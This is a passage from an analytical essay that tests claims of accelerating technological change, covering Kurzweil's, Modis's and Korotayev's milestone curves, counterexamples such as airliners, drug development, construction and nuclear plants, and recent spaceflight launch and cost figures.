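The point for the printing press would move farthest from the line, but only by a fifth of a power of ten. Franklin's chart would have looked almost as straight as Kurzweil's, so Kelly is right about its appearance.

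He is less convincing about the date. A curve fitted to the same events gives the same date no matter when the observer lives. To get a singularity in 1800, Franklin would have needed a different list, with more entries from the eighteenth century, and Schmidhuber gives a reason to think Franklin would have had one.

Schmidhuber imagines a historian looking back from 1525. Western book printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If each gap is half as long as the one before, the remaining gaps add up to 24 years, so the sequence converges around 1540. The historian would have found this pattern in events that seemed decisive at the time.

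In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. As an example, Lanier listed the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. These events come closer and closer together, pointing to a moral singularity around 1969, which didn't happen. Lanier thought the trend was real but that other processes interrupted or balanced it.

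Schmidhuber also made his own list. It starts with the spread of modern humans from Africa about 40,000 years ago, and each interval between milestones is half as long as the one before, so the dates converge on 2040. He told readers to be skeptical of it because he was born in 1963 and wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked out patterns that suited him. Still, the next milestone on the list was due in 2020, and the arrival of powerful language models fits that date within a few years. The two after that would be due in 2030 and 2035.

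### Do independent lists escape the problem?

Using fifteen lists instead of one reduces the risk that Kurzweil chose events to suit his argument, but it helps less if everyone who makes such a list remembers the past in the same lopsided way. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary and so presumably share a bias.

The fifteen lists are also less independent than they look. Two are Modis's own, and he used at least ten of the other thirteen as sources for his 2002 compilation.

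A better case comes from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who compiled a list at about the same time as Modis without knowing of his work. Korotayev (2025) compared the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Panov used thirty sources, eighteen of them by Russian scientists, and shared none with Modis. At least seven of Modis's milestones are missing from Panov's list, and only one, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date on both. Yet the pace of milestones speeds up in almost the same way on both lists.

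This agreement is strong evidence that neither man invented the pattern, but it doesn't show where the pattern comes from. Korotayev's finding is what we should expect if history really accelerated, since two good samples of it should show the same acceleration. We should also expect it if people remember the more distant past in less detail. Panov and Modis both wrote in the early 2000s, so they looked back from about the same time, and their lists should have the same spacing even where the events differ.

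Modis's list seems to have lost some detail about the distant past. Its sixth milestone combines the Cambrian explosion with the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, a span of roughly 200 million years. In contrast, the steam engine, the aeroplane, the transistor and the internet belong to four separate milestones within about 220 years.

A later version of the list has another built-in source of regular spacing. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) sorts 128 events into time bins that grow geometrically toward the past, then takes the peaks as milestones. Wider bins merge events that narrower ones would separate, so the method limits how many milestones can fall between any date and one ten times as long ago. The pattern survives in the new list even though two events have switched order. The earlier list had *Homo sapiens*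 emerging 555,000 years ago and people taming fire 325,000 years ago, whereas the new one has fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 267,000 years ago.

Modis takes the memory objection seriously. He recalls someone telling him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He wrote in 2012 that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". In 2025 he replied that the most important events are probably remembered, and that people usually recognise them at once. That reply is hard to test because nobody can list the events that everyone has forgotten. His new list also includes social media, in the same milestone as AI.

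People's better memory of recent events can't explain the whole pattern, however. Archaeologists don't depend on what people remember, and they find stone tools that changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years. An industrial revolution 300,000 years ago would have left traces. Technology surely changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, as the chart shows. The objection is much stronger for the last few centuries of the chart, where a few choices determine whether the pace still appears to be rising.

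Comparing lists from different periods would be a better test. If milestones bunch near the present because historians remember recent events better, the lists they drew up in 1800 or 1900 should bunch around those years, and later historians should have dropped many of the entries. If change really has sped up, the older lists should thin out toward their own dates when compared with modern ones.

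### Modis's competing forecasts

Modis uses the same milestones to argue against a singularity. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes all milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. In his units, a milestone followed by a fifty-year gap adds 0.02, and one followed by a five-year gap adds 0.2.

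This "complexity" therefore contains no information beyond the dates. When Modis finds that complexity is reaching a peak, he means that milestones will stop arriving at shorter and shorter intervals. The calculation also depends on treating the Big Bang, the first flowering plants and the internet as equally important.

He fitted two curves to the values, plotting them against each milestone's number in the sequence rather than its calendar year. In the exponential fit, complexity grows by the same factor from each milestone to the next. The other fit is a bell-shaped curve that rises, peaks and declines, as the growth rate does in logistic growth. The table shows the dates each curve gives for the milestones after the internet, which Modis dates to 1995. The ranges in the last column come from two versions of his 2025 data.

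| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Logistic, before AI | Logistic, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI itself) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) rejected the exponential trend. By his calculation at the time, it predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he had seen none. In 2022 he counted five missing milestones, the last due in 2021.

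The curve Modis calls an exponential accelerates faster than steady exponential growth would. Each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the one before, and the first gap after 1995 is nearly fourteen years. Infinitely many such gaps add up to only 26 years, so the curve reaches a mathematical singularity in 2021. The curve's failure rules out that singularity, but not steady exponential growth in calendar time.

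The test also wasn't blind. Modis had predicted that there would be no new milestones after the internet, and he decided for himself that nothing since then qualified. A supporter of the exponential could have proposed the smartphone for 2008 and gene editing for 2015. But the memory objection implies that a list-maker in 2022 should have found the 2010s full of milestones, so the fact that Modis found none counts somewhat against it.

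The case for the logistic curve was weak even before AI. Modis reports that the logistic and exponential curves fit about equally well except at the latest data point. That point is the 45-year gap between a cluster of milestones around 1950 (nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor) and the internet around 1995. The exponential curve implies a gap of about 29 years. But Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer, in about 1976. Adding it would split the 45 years into gaps of 26 and 19 years, and most of the evidence for a slowdown would disappear.

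In the 2025 paper, Modis shortens the history to 14 milestones, from the taming of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. His events come from Sagan, Boyer, a list he made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, a ChatGPT list that he edited, and a few scientists' suggestions. The ChatGPT list is hardly an independent source, since ChatGPT was trained on what people have written about history.

The logistic forecast put the next milestone in 2033, and Modis had suggested that it might include AI. He dates AI's arrival to 2023, ten years earlier. That is 28 years after the internet, compared with 38 on the logistic curve and about 14 on the exponential, so the logistic was closer. But this result depends on the 2023 date, which is reasonable because Modis dates milestones by when society began to feel their effects. If he had chosen 2012, when neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition,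 the gap would have been 17 years and the exponential would have been closer.

The logistic curve still fits the data after the revision, but it is weaker as a forecast. Adding one milestone moved the predicted date of the next from 2078 to about 2050. It also moved the curve's peak from the internet to a point three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI. In 2002 Modis concluded that "we are sitting on top of the world", and he reached the same conclusion in 2025. The peak moves forward with the observer, which is the same weakness Kelly saw in the singularity.

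The data do not yet show the decline. Modis notes that everything before the Renaissance fits a plain exponential and hardly affects the forecast. From the Renaissance onward, the successive gaps are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, so he is effectively fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to five numbers. Each gap is shorter than the one before, but the shortening has become less steep, which gives the logistic some support. His fit explains 98.5% of the variation, but he reports no exponential fit to the new data for comparison.

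If another milestone as important as AI arrived in the 2030s, the logistic forecast would have been wrong twice in the same direction. Even that test would require judgement about what counts as a new milestone and what is merely more AI. Boyer, whose list Modis and Kurzweil both used, expected the next two milestones to be human devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

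Korotayev, a historian and social scientist, examined the same data and found that both Kurzweil and Modis had missed the simplest description. He divided 1 by each gap between milestones to get a rate per year, then looked for the curve that best fit 27 of Modis's 28 milestones, leaving out the Big Bang. The best fit was rate = 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. This curve is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029, and it accounts for 99.9% of the variation, compared with 28% for an exponential in calendar time. Panov's list gives a nearly identical curve that becomes infinite in 2027.

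Korotayev is right that the pattern is hyperbolic. He also points out that Kurzweil illustrates a mathematical singularity with the curve y = 1/x a few pages after the milestone charts in his book, but doesn't notice that the milestones follow the same kind of curve.

The close fit is less impressive than it sounds. If the rate is about 2 divided by the time remaining, each gap is about half the time remaining, as in the list that ran 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years. Almost any list of this type will fit well, because if each milestone is between 1.5 and 10 times as old as the next, its rate multiplied by its age always lies between 1.1 and 3. That range is tiny compared with the range of the rates themselves, which cover eight powers of ten.

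The date of the singularity is much less certain than the shape of the curve. With Korotayev's constant, each gap between milestones implies a different date. The gap after democracy and the city-states gives 1611, the one after the invention of zero gives about 2410, and the last three on the list give 2032, 2003 and 2042. The date of 2029 therefore depends mostly on a few recent milestones, where disagreement about what belongs on the list matters most.

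We can also now check some of the formula's predictions. It puts the next milestones after the internet in 1995 at about 2012, 2020 and 2024, but Modis's updated list has only one, in 2023. The formula predicts four milestones a year by the middle of 2028, and about two a day on the last day of that year. Events that transform civilisation take years to spread, so the pattern has to break down before then, if it hasn't already.

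Korotayev thinks the singular date is better treated as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow. He does not expect a Kurzweil-style explosion. World population growth also slowed after following a similar hyperbola, one published in 1960. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire mention ageing populations and the growing difficulty of managing complex societies as possible causes of a wider slowdown.

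These reasons come from outside the milestone data, because the hyperbola can't show what happens after its singular date. A slowdown is plausible because population growth slowed, but the pace of change could also level off at a high rate. Korotayev and LePoire describe the question as still under debate.

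## Were the exponential examples cherry-picked?

Kurzweil's milestone chart has no unit of progress, but most of his other charts do. The second chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* plots memory per dollar, processor speed, hard-drive capacity, internet hosts, the size of a genetic database and citations in nanotechnology. Critics accept many of these curves but say he picked them because they rise. If so, the curves show that some technologies improve exponentially, but not that technology in general does.

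### The charge

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Nordmann compared his life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s, died in the 1960s, and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers and the birth-control pill. He accused believers in the singularity of applying the growth curve of Moore's law to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind.

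The comparison is another list of milestones, with the usual weakness of such lists. One reader replied with a long list of changes since about 1957, from MRI scanners to container shipping. Another noticed that the article's illustration showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Nordmann also wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", although the age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by roughly 70% since 1970.

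*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the charge more directly. It argued that plenty of technologies had violated the law of accelerating returns and that Kurzweil didn't mention them. The review didn't name any, and a commenter replied, "Please give three examples." The answers included computer clock speed, nuclear power, transport, crop yields, drug discovery and construction.

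*Moore's Curse* (2015), an IEEE Spectrum article by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, concluded that most technologies outside microchips improve by 1.5 to 3% a year, compared with 46% for Moore's law. American corn yields had grown by 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations grew by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century, and that of indoor lighting by 2.6% a year from 1881 to 2014. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year.

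These figures are consistent with exponential growth, since a steady 2% a year still means doubling every 35 years. But they count against the claim that fast growth is general. They also give no sign of acceleration, although an average between two dates can't show whether the rate rose or fell in between.

### Five ways to get an exponential

Anyone drawing a curve of progress has to choose a technology, a measure, a period, a scale for the graph, and which successive technologies to join into one line. Each choice can be reasonable, but each can also produce an exponential if the person making it already knows which option gives the best curve.

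Critics who call the examples cherry-picked usually mean the choice of technology. Kurzweil's chapter covers hard drives but not airliners, and a reader who saw only airliners would get the opposite impression of the late twentieth century.

The choice of measure matters just as much. For example, *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) looked for a Moore's law of genetic complexity. The total DNA in a cell shows no useful trend, because some single-celled organisms have far more than humans do, so the paper counted only functional DNA that doesn't repeat. This gave a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with a doubling time of 376 million years. Extending the line back to a single pair of DNA letters put the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. There are good biological reasons to leave out repeated DNA, but the date also requires the growth rate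 to have held steady for billions of years before the first data point.

Several of Kurzweil's measures count use or activity rather than performance. The numbers of internet hosts and nanotechnology citations can grow while the technology stays the same. Commenters on LessWrong made a similar complaint about his charts of installed solar power.

Nordmann's article has a good example of a badly chosen period. In 2002, people using brain–computer interfaces could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. But two data points aren't enough to tell what kind of growth this was. If the rate rose by the same number of bits each year, it would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020, far slower than speech. If it multiplied by twenty every four years, it would reach about 180,000, more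 than two hundred times faster than speech.

The actual result fell between the two. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, close to half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann had dismissed the forecast because sending each bit took so much concentration. The new implants avoided that problem by reading the brain signals that control the muscles used in speech.

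Kurzweil himself showed the effect of scale in his 2001 essay by plotting the number of internet hosts twice. On the linear axis, the internet seems to come from nowhere in the mid-1990s, while on the logarithmic axis it grows predictably throughout. The logarithmic version is more informative, but it also makes errors look small. Kurzweil's recent chart for computing covers a 20-quadrillion-fold rise, so a machine half as good as the trend predicts sits below the line by less than 2% of the chart's height.

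Kurzweil gets a single curve for computing by joining five kinds of machine. This is fair if each machine does the same job as the last. But people choose the successor with hindsight, and they can stop the chart when no successor arrives. Smil's figures for travel between continents show both effects. The speed rose from 35 km/h for an ocean liner in 1900 to 885 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958, an average of 5.6% a year. Neither ships nor jets alone improved nearly that much. In 1958, the combined record would have looked like strong evidence for Kurzweil's view of successive paradigms.

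### Airliners

No new paradigm replaced the subsonic jet. The Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. If the trend from 1900 to 1958 had continued, airliners in 2026 would fly at about 39,000 km/h, much faster than the International Space Station.

Concorde flew at more than twice the speed of the 707, but airlines retired it in 2003 and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. The American company Boom flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025, but the plane carried no passengers.

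Passenger aircraft speeds plateaued because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so faster aircraft burn much more fuel per seat, and most passengers prefer a cheaper ticket to a shorter flight. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 to prevent sonic booms. Military aircraft speeds stagnated partly because satellites did some of the work better. As a LessWrong commenter pointed out, satellites took over much of the work of the Blackbird, the fastest spy plane.

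### New drugs

Scannell and his colleagues report in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. They named the trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

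The figure has stopped falling. In a recent interview, Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said it had "bumped around flat" since 2010. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, above its average of 38 a year since 2007. But half of them were for rare diseases, so fewer patients benefit than the number of approvals suggests. Costs have also kept rising. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that taking a drug from discovery to launch cost large companies $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010.

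Scannell gives several causes. Regulators became stricter, especially after the thalidomide disaster, and companies got used to solving problems by spending more. The most interesting cause is the industry's own success. Old drugs remain effective and become cheap when their patents expire, so a new drug has to beat a growing number of good alternatives. Generics rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. Competition from old drugs pushes research toward diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which tests in animals and cells poorly predict what will work in people.

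The series is also an imperfect measure because it counts every approval equally, so a vaccine that ends a pandemic adds as much as a drug that is slightly better than its rivals. Correcting for this could change the size of the decline, but is unlikely to eliminate a hundredfold drop.

### Construction

Potter (2025) cites McKinsey's estimate that output per hour in American construction rose only 1.1-fold between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6-fold in manufacturing and 16.1-fold in agriculture. That small gain combines an earlier rise with a later fall. Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024* cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that productivity in the whole economy more than doubled while construction's fell by 30%.

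Economists first suspected that the statistics were wrong. To measure output, they have to remove inflation from spending on buildings, and if they mistake improvements in quality for inflation, they will underestimate progress. Some evidence for this comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, described in ENR's *Productivity gains found in new data*, which found rising productivity in the parts of the construction industry with the most reliable price data.

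Measurement error doesn't seem to explain the whole decline, though. *Why is productivity falling in the US construction sector* (2025) reports that researchers using other methods still find falling productivity. It also mentions stricter land-use rules and a shortage of large empty sites where builders can put up many similar houses at once.

Technology has contributed little to construction productivity since the 1960s. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated* notes that bulldozers, concrete mixers and cranes were all available by the 1950s. Factory-made housing supplied about a third of new homes at its peak between 1960 and 1970, but its share has since fallen to 5%. The market hasn't corrected the problem either. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* finds that states with more productive builders don't gain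 a larger share of the work and may lose some.

No physical law prevents faster building, so regulation and the way the industry is organised are more likely explanations. The effect on the wider economy is large for a sector that makes up about 4.5% of American GDP. The Richmond Fed cites an estimate that if construction productivity had grown by even 1% a year since 1970, economy-wide productivity growth would have been about 0.18 percentage points higher each year.

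### Nuclear plants

The cheapest American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest. Many reactors still unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 cost several thousand. The two newest large reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost roughly $11,000 per kilowatt excluding interest, or about $7,600 in 2010 dollars.

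Nuclear reactors still boil water by splitting uranium, so physics can't explain an eightfold rise in their cost. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell.

That points to national conditions. American builders often had to change their designs during construction because safety rules changed, and each delay raised the cost. New orders then nearly stopped, so few crews built the same design twice. Nuclear plants are also large construction projects, so the two series overlap. Listing nuclear power, skyscrapers and construction costs as three separate counterexamples partly counts the same problem three times.

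### Does the law cover only information technology?

Defenders can fairly reply to all four cases that the law applies to information technology. Aircraft and concrete must move or support heavy things, but a bit can be stored in an ever smaller space. On this view, other fields should speed up as they come to depend on information. *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 opinion piece in *The Christian Science Monitor*, argued along these lines that growth in computing would lead to a solution to global warming.

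Kurzweil's 2001 essay claimed more broadly that the law of accelerating returns "applies to all of technology" and to every genuine evolutionary process, and that information technologies simply allow very precise measurements of it. On that reading, slow aircraft still count against the law. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, tied the yearly doubling of price-performance to "information-based technologies" but still presented the law as covering all technological evolution. By 2012, in his book *How to Create a Mind*, he was claiming that an information technology's basic measures of price-performance and capacity follow precise exponential paths.

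The narrower version is more plausible, but it needs a definition of information technology that doesn't depend on how fast a field improves. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber quote popular books that use the term very broadly. One of them, *Abundance*, describes almost every component of medicine as an information technology. If a field qualifies only while it is improving quickly, no evidence can count against the claim.

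The claim becomes testable if we decide in advance to include only devices that store, send or process information, and some results go against it. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but that growth in memory had slowed. The capacity of the main type of memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades (59% a year), doubled every two years from 1998 (41% a year), and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010 (19% a year).

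Miniaturisation also fell short. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, and that the rate was rising. Even at a constant rate, parts would have become about sixty times smaller by 2025. The spacing between transistors on Intel's most advanced chips shrank from about 320 nanometres to about 50, a factor of six or seven.

Genome sequencing is one excellent example in favour of the claim that other fields speed up once they depend on information. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $9 million in mid-2007 to less than $8,000 in late 2011. The cost fell far faster than the pace of Moore's law as machines began to read millions of DNA fragments at once.

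DNA sequencing, chemical screening and computer-aided design all improved enormously while the number of new drugs per dollar fell. Scannell attributes the decline to the tools' failure to improve predictions of whether a drug will work in patients. About 90% of drug projects that reach human trials fail. He calculates that raising the correlation between laboratory and patient results by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds.

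A LessWrong commenter suggested applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If computers make a share p of a job s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/[(1 − p) + p/s] times faster. Making half the job a thousand times faster therefore makes the whole job only about twice as fast, and doing the same for nine-tenths of it makes the whole job about ten times as fast. The slow part soon takes up nearly all the remaining time, so further improvements to the fast part hardly shorten the job.

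The share isn't fixed, however. If a simulation could replace most animal tests or part of a clinical trial, the slow step would speed up. Scannell thinks AI could help in this way where researchers start with good human data, but would only produce wrong answers faster if they fed it data from poor biological models. A lasting rise in useful drugs per dollar would support the defenders' claim. If the figure stays flat through another decade of much better AI, defenders could say that medicine has not yet become an information technology, but then it would be hard to see what their claim predicts.

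A technology evidently doesn't have to process information to improve quickly. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by more than 90% between 2010 and 2024. *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, had explained that batteries hadn't improved exponentially because they were chemical rather than digital.

### Critics can cherry-pick too

Critics have the same five choices as Kurzweil. Anyone who measured hard drives in the years after 2011 would have found almost no improvement in storage per dollar, but floods in Thailand had destroyed several factories. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubted Kurzweil's solar forecast partly because installation costs had been flat from 2005 to 2010.

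Examples of deceleration can also be extrapolated too far. *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a blog post, extended Eroom's law until developing a single drug would cost more than the world's economic output, and projected that medical progress would stop in 2329. The post called this extrapolation ludicrous, and the decline it was based on had already levelled off.

The same field can look slow or fast depending on the measure. In the table, the farm labour figure comes from the 16.1-fold rise that Potter cites. The LED figure comes from Haitz's law, an industry rule of thumb that the cost of a given amount of light falls tenfold each decade.

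| Field | A slow measure | A faster measure |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Corn per acre: 2% a year since 1950 | Output per hour worked: 4.5% a year, 1947–2010 |
| Lighting | Light per watt indoors: 2.6% a year, 1881–2014 | LED light per dollar: about 26% a year |
| Computing | Clock speed: exponential growth ended in 2004 | Computations per dollar: growth continued |

Some of the slow measures also have upper limits. A lamp can't turn more than 100% of its electricity into light, and a turbine can't turn more than 100% of its heat into power, so neither efficiency could have kept pace with Moore's law for long. Cost has no such fixed limit. Smil's choice to measure efficiency is still reasonable for someone interested in energy use, but it guarantees a large contrast with microchips.

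The critics' few clear exceptions are enough to refute a law that covers all of technology. They are much weaker evidence of how common slow technologies are, because the commenter on LessWrong asked for counterexamples and people looked for technologies that had stalled. Kurzweil had likewise looked for technologies that had not stalled. Only a sample chosen without regard to how fast the technologies improved could show which kind is typical.

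## How slow have spaceflight and solar power been?

For decades, spaceflight and solar power were easy examples of technologies that had failed to accelerate. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in 1972, and solar panels were long an expensive way to power satellites and pocket calculators. Parts of both technologies have since improved very quickly, while other parts have hardly improved.

### How far and how fast people have flown

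In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, rose about 330 km above the Earth. Nine years later the crew of Apollo 13 reached 400,171 km, roughly 1,200 times as far. On average, the record distance doubled every ten or eleven months, slightly faster than the number of components on a chip did in the same decade.

Apollo 13's distance record stood for 56 years. On 6 April 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the four astronauts of Artemis II, the first crewed mission in its programme to return to the Moon, had broken it. They reached 406,771 km from Earth, according to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026). That is 1.6% farther than Apollo 13 went, an improvement of about 0.03% a year.

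The crew of Apollo 10 set the human speed record, about 39,900 km/h, on their way home in May 1969, and it still stands. OPB gives a projected re-entry speed of 39,668 km/h for Artemis II, just short of the record.

These two records make spaceflight look more stagnant than it has been. A capsule returning from the Moon reaches about 11 km per second whatever rocket launched it, because the Earth's gravity sets the speed. Any trip around the Moon also takes the crew roughly 400,000 km from Earth, so the distance record can only rise in jumps. The next jump would be to Mars, which is more than a hundred times as far away even at its closest.

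Counting journeys is a fairer way to measure progress in human spaceflight, but the record is still poor. Nine Apollo missions took 24 people to the Moon between December 1968 and December 1972, and 12 of them walked on it. Nobody left low Earth orbit again until Artemis II, more than 53 years later. Its crew flew past the Moon without landing or entering orbit, though Apollo 8 had orbited it in 1968.

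Cutmore reports in *Artemis II in pictures* (2026) that the next mission, Artemis III, will practise docking with commercial lunar landers in low Earth orbit in mid-2027, and that Artemis IV may attempt a landing as early as 2028. Even if NASA keeps to that schedule, 56 years will have passed between crewed Moon landings.

Travel to Earth orbit hasn't grown much either. In 1985, nine Space Shuttle flights filled 58 seats. In 2025, eight crewed flights carried 28 people to orbit, and by early December 2026, six had carried 21 that year. Critics who say human spaceflight stalled after Apollo are still largely right.

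### Launches and tonnes

Uncrewed rockets have a different history. Launch teams around the world tried to reach orbit about 140 times in 1967, at the height of the space race. The yearly number fell to about 55 in the mid-2000s and didn't pass the 1967 level until 2021. In 2025 it reached a record 329, according to *Satellite statistics* on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website, Jonathan's Space Pages.

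The number of launch attempts grew by about 5% a year between 2005 and 2020, and by about 24% a year between 2020 and 2025. That is acceleration in the strict sense, but it may already be over. There were 286 attempts in 2026 by 5 December, a pace that would leave the year's total a little below that of 2025.

A small rocket carrying one satellite and a large one carrying dozens each count as one launch, so mass is a better measure of output. Jonathan's Space Pages puts the payload launched in 2025 at 3,194 tonnes, also a record and 7% of everything launched since 1957. A partial count for 2026 is 2,121 tonnes.

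The older part of this series counts each Shuttle orbiter as payload, even though the orbiter returned to Earth. The Shuttle's 134 flights to orbit, at 80 to 100 tonnes each, account for roughly a quarter of the all-time total of 45,790 tonnes. Without them, the totals for the 1980s and 1990s would be lower and the recent rise would look steeper.

Estimates also differ for recent years. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* puts the mass launched to orbit in 2025 at only 2,700 tonnes. In its *S-1/A* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the rocket company SpaceX claims to have launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023. SpaceX's own total for 2025 is 82% of BryceTech's figure, which supports the claim, but only 69% of McDowell's, which does not.

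SpaceX is responsible for most of the recent boom in spaceflight. It reports that it put 1,210 tonnes into orbit in 2023, 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025, increases of 40% and then 30%. In the first quarter of 2026 it launched 556 tonnes, 24% more than a year earlier. This is very fast growth, but the growth rate is falling.

SpaceX is also its own largest customer. Of its 165 Falcon rocket launches in 2025, 123 were for Starlink, its satellite internet service, according to the investor newsletter longyield. Falling launch costs made Starlink affordable, and Starlink then provided the demand that sustained the launches. Growth in launches therefore depends on how many internet satellites the world needs.

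### What it costs to launch a kilogram

People say spaceflight is advancing again mainly because launches have become cheaper. SpaceX, citing NASA, puts the historical average launch cost at $18,500 per kilogram and the cost on its main rocket, Falcon 9, at about $2,700, which is 85% less.

The $2,700 figure comes from *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, a 2018 paper by Harry Jones of NASA. Jones divided SpaceX's advertised launch price at the time, $62 million, by a maximum load of 22.8 tonnes. But a Falcon 9 can lift that much only if SpaceX gives up the booster, the rocket's lower stage, and the advertised price assumed SpaceX would recover it. SpaceX also credits the saving to the first Falcon 9 of 2010, which could lift less than half as much.

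An estimate based on actual loads is higher. SpaceX's launches in 2025 carried an average of 13 tonnes. At the current list price, which longyield puts at about $74 million, that comes to $5,700 per kilogram.

The price customers pay is also very different from SpaceX's own cost. Longyield estimates that flying a Falcon 9 with a well-used booster costs SpaceX less than $28 million, or about $2,200 per kilogram at the same average load. This is an outside estimate; New Space Economy notes that the company's filings don't disclose the internal cost of a launch.

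SpaceX's accounts suggest that its space division has a wide margin before the development of Starship, its next rocket, is counted. The division lost $657 million in 2025 after spending $3 billion on research and development for Starship. Without that spending, it would have made about $2.3 billion on revenue of $4.1 billion.

The table compares these figures with those for older rockets. The figures are in dollars of different years, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

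| Rocket | Dollars per kilogram | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V, 1967–1973 | about 9,000 | Cost of one launch at full load, without development |
| Space Shuttle, 1981–2011 | 54,500 | $1.5 billion per flight, at full load |
| Space Shuttle | about 16,000 | NASA's figure of $450 million per flight, at full load |
| Falcon 9 | 2,700 | 2018 price, at a load that sacrifices the booster |
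| Falcon 9 | 5,700 | 2026 list price, at the average load |
| Falcon 9 | under 2,200 | Estimated cost to SpaceX, at the average load |
| Starship | 10–100 | Target |

How fast launch costs have fallen depends heavily on the starting point. If we compare full loads, Falcon 9 was 95% cheaper than the Shuttle but only 70% cheaper than the Saturn V, which flew half a century earlier. The drop from the Saturn V averages 2.4% a year, in the same range as Smil's figures for corn and steam turbines. Much of the recent progress has made up for the Shuttle, which cost more than the Saturn V.

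The list price has also been fairly flat since 2018. It rose from $62 million to about $74 million, but fell by roughly a tenth after inflation. During those years SpaceX learned to fly the same booster as many as 34 times, but it had little reason to pass the savings on because no rival was close to its price. Launch technology therefore seems to have stalled again if judged only by price, even though SpaceX's internal costs have probably fallen steadily.

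### The price Starship promises

SpaceX discards Falcon 9's upper stage on every flight. It designed Starship so that both stages can return and fly again, and says the current version should carry 100 tonnes to orbit.

SpaceX's Starship first flew in 2023. It first reached orbit on its 14th test, on 28 September 2026, and released its first satellites there, as Wall reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026). On the next flight, the upper stage spent most of a day in orbit. On 14 November it returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it with mechanical arms, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026).

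SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster on that flight too, but diverted it to a splashdown in the Gulf of Mexico. According to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026), the company has not yet recovered a booster of the current version, although it caught three earlier ones and flew two of them again. November's catch was the first for an upper stage, so nobody knows yet how much work these stages will need between flights.

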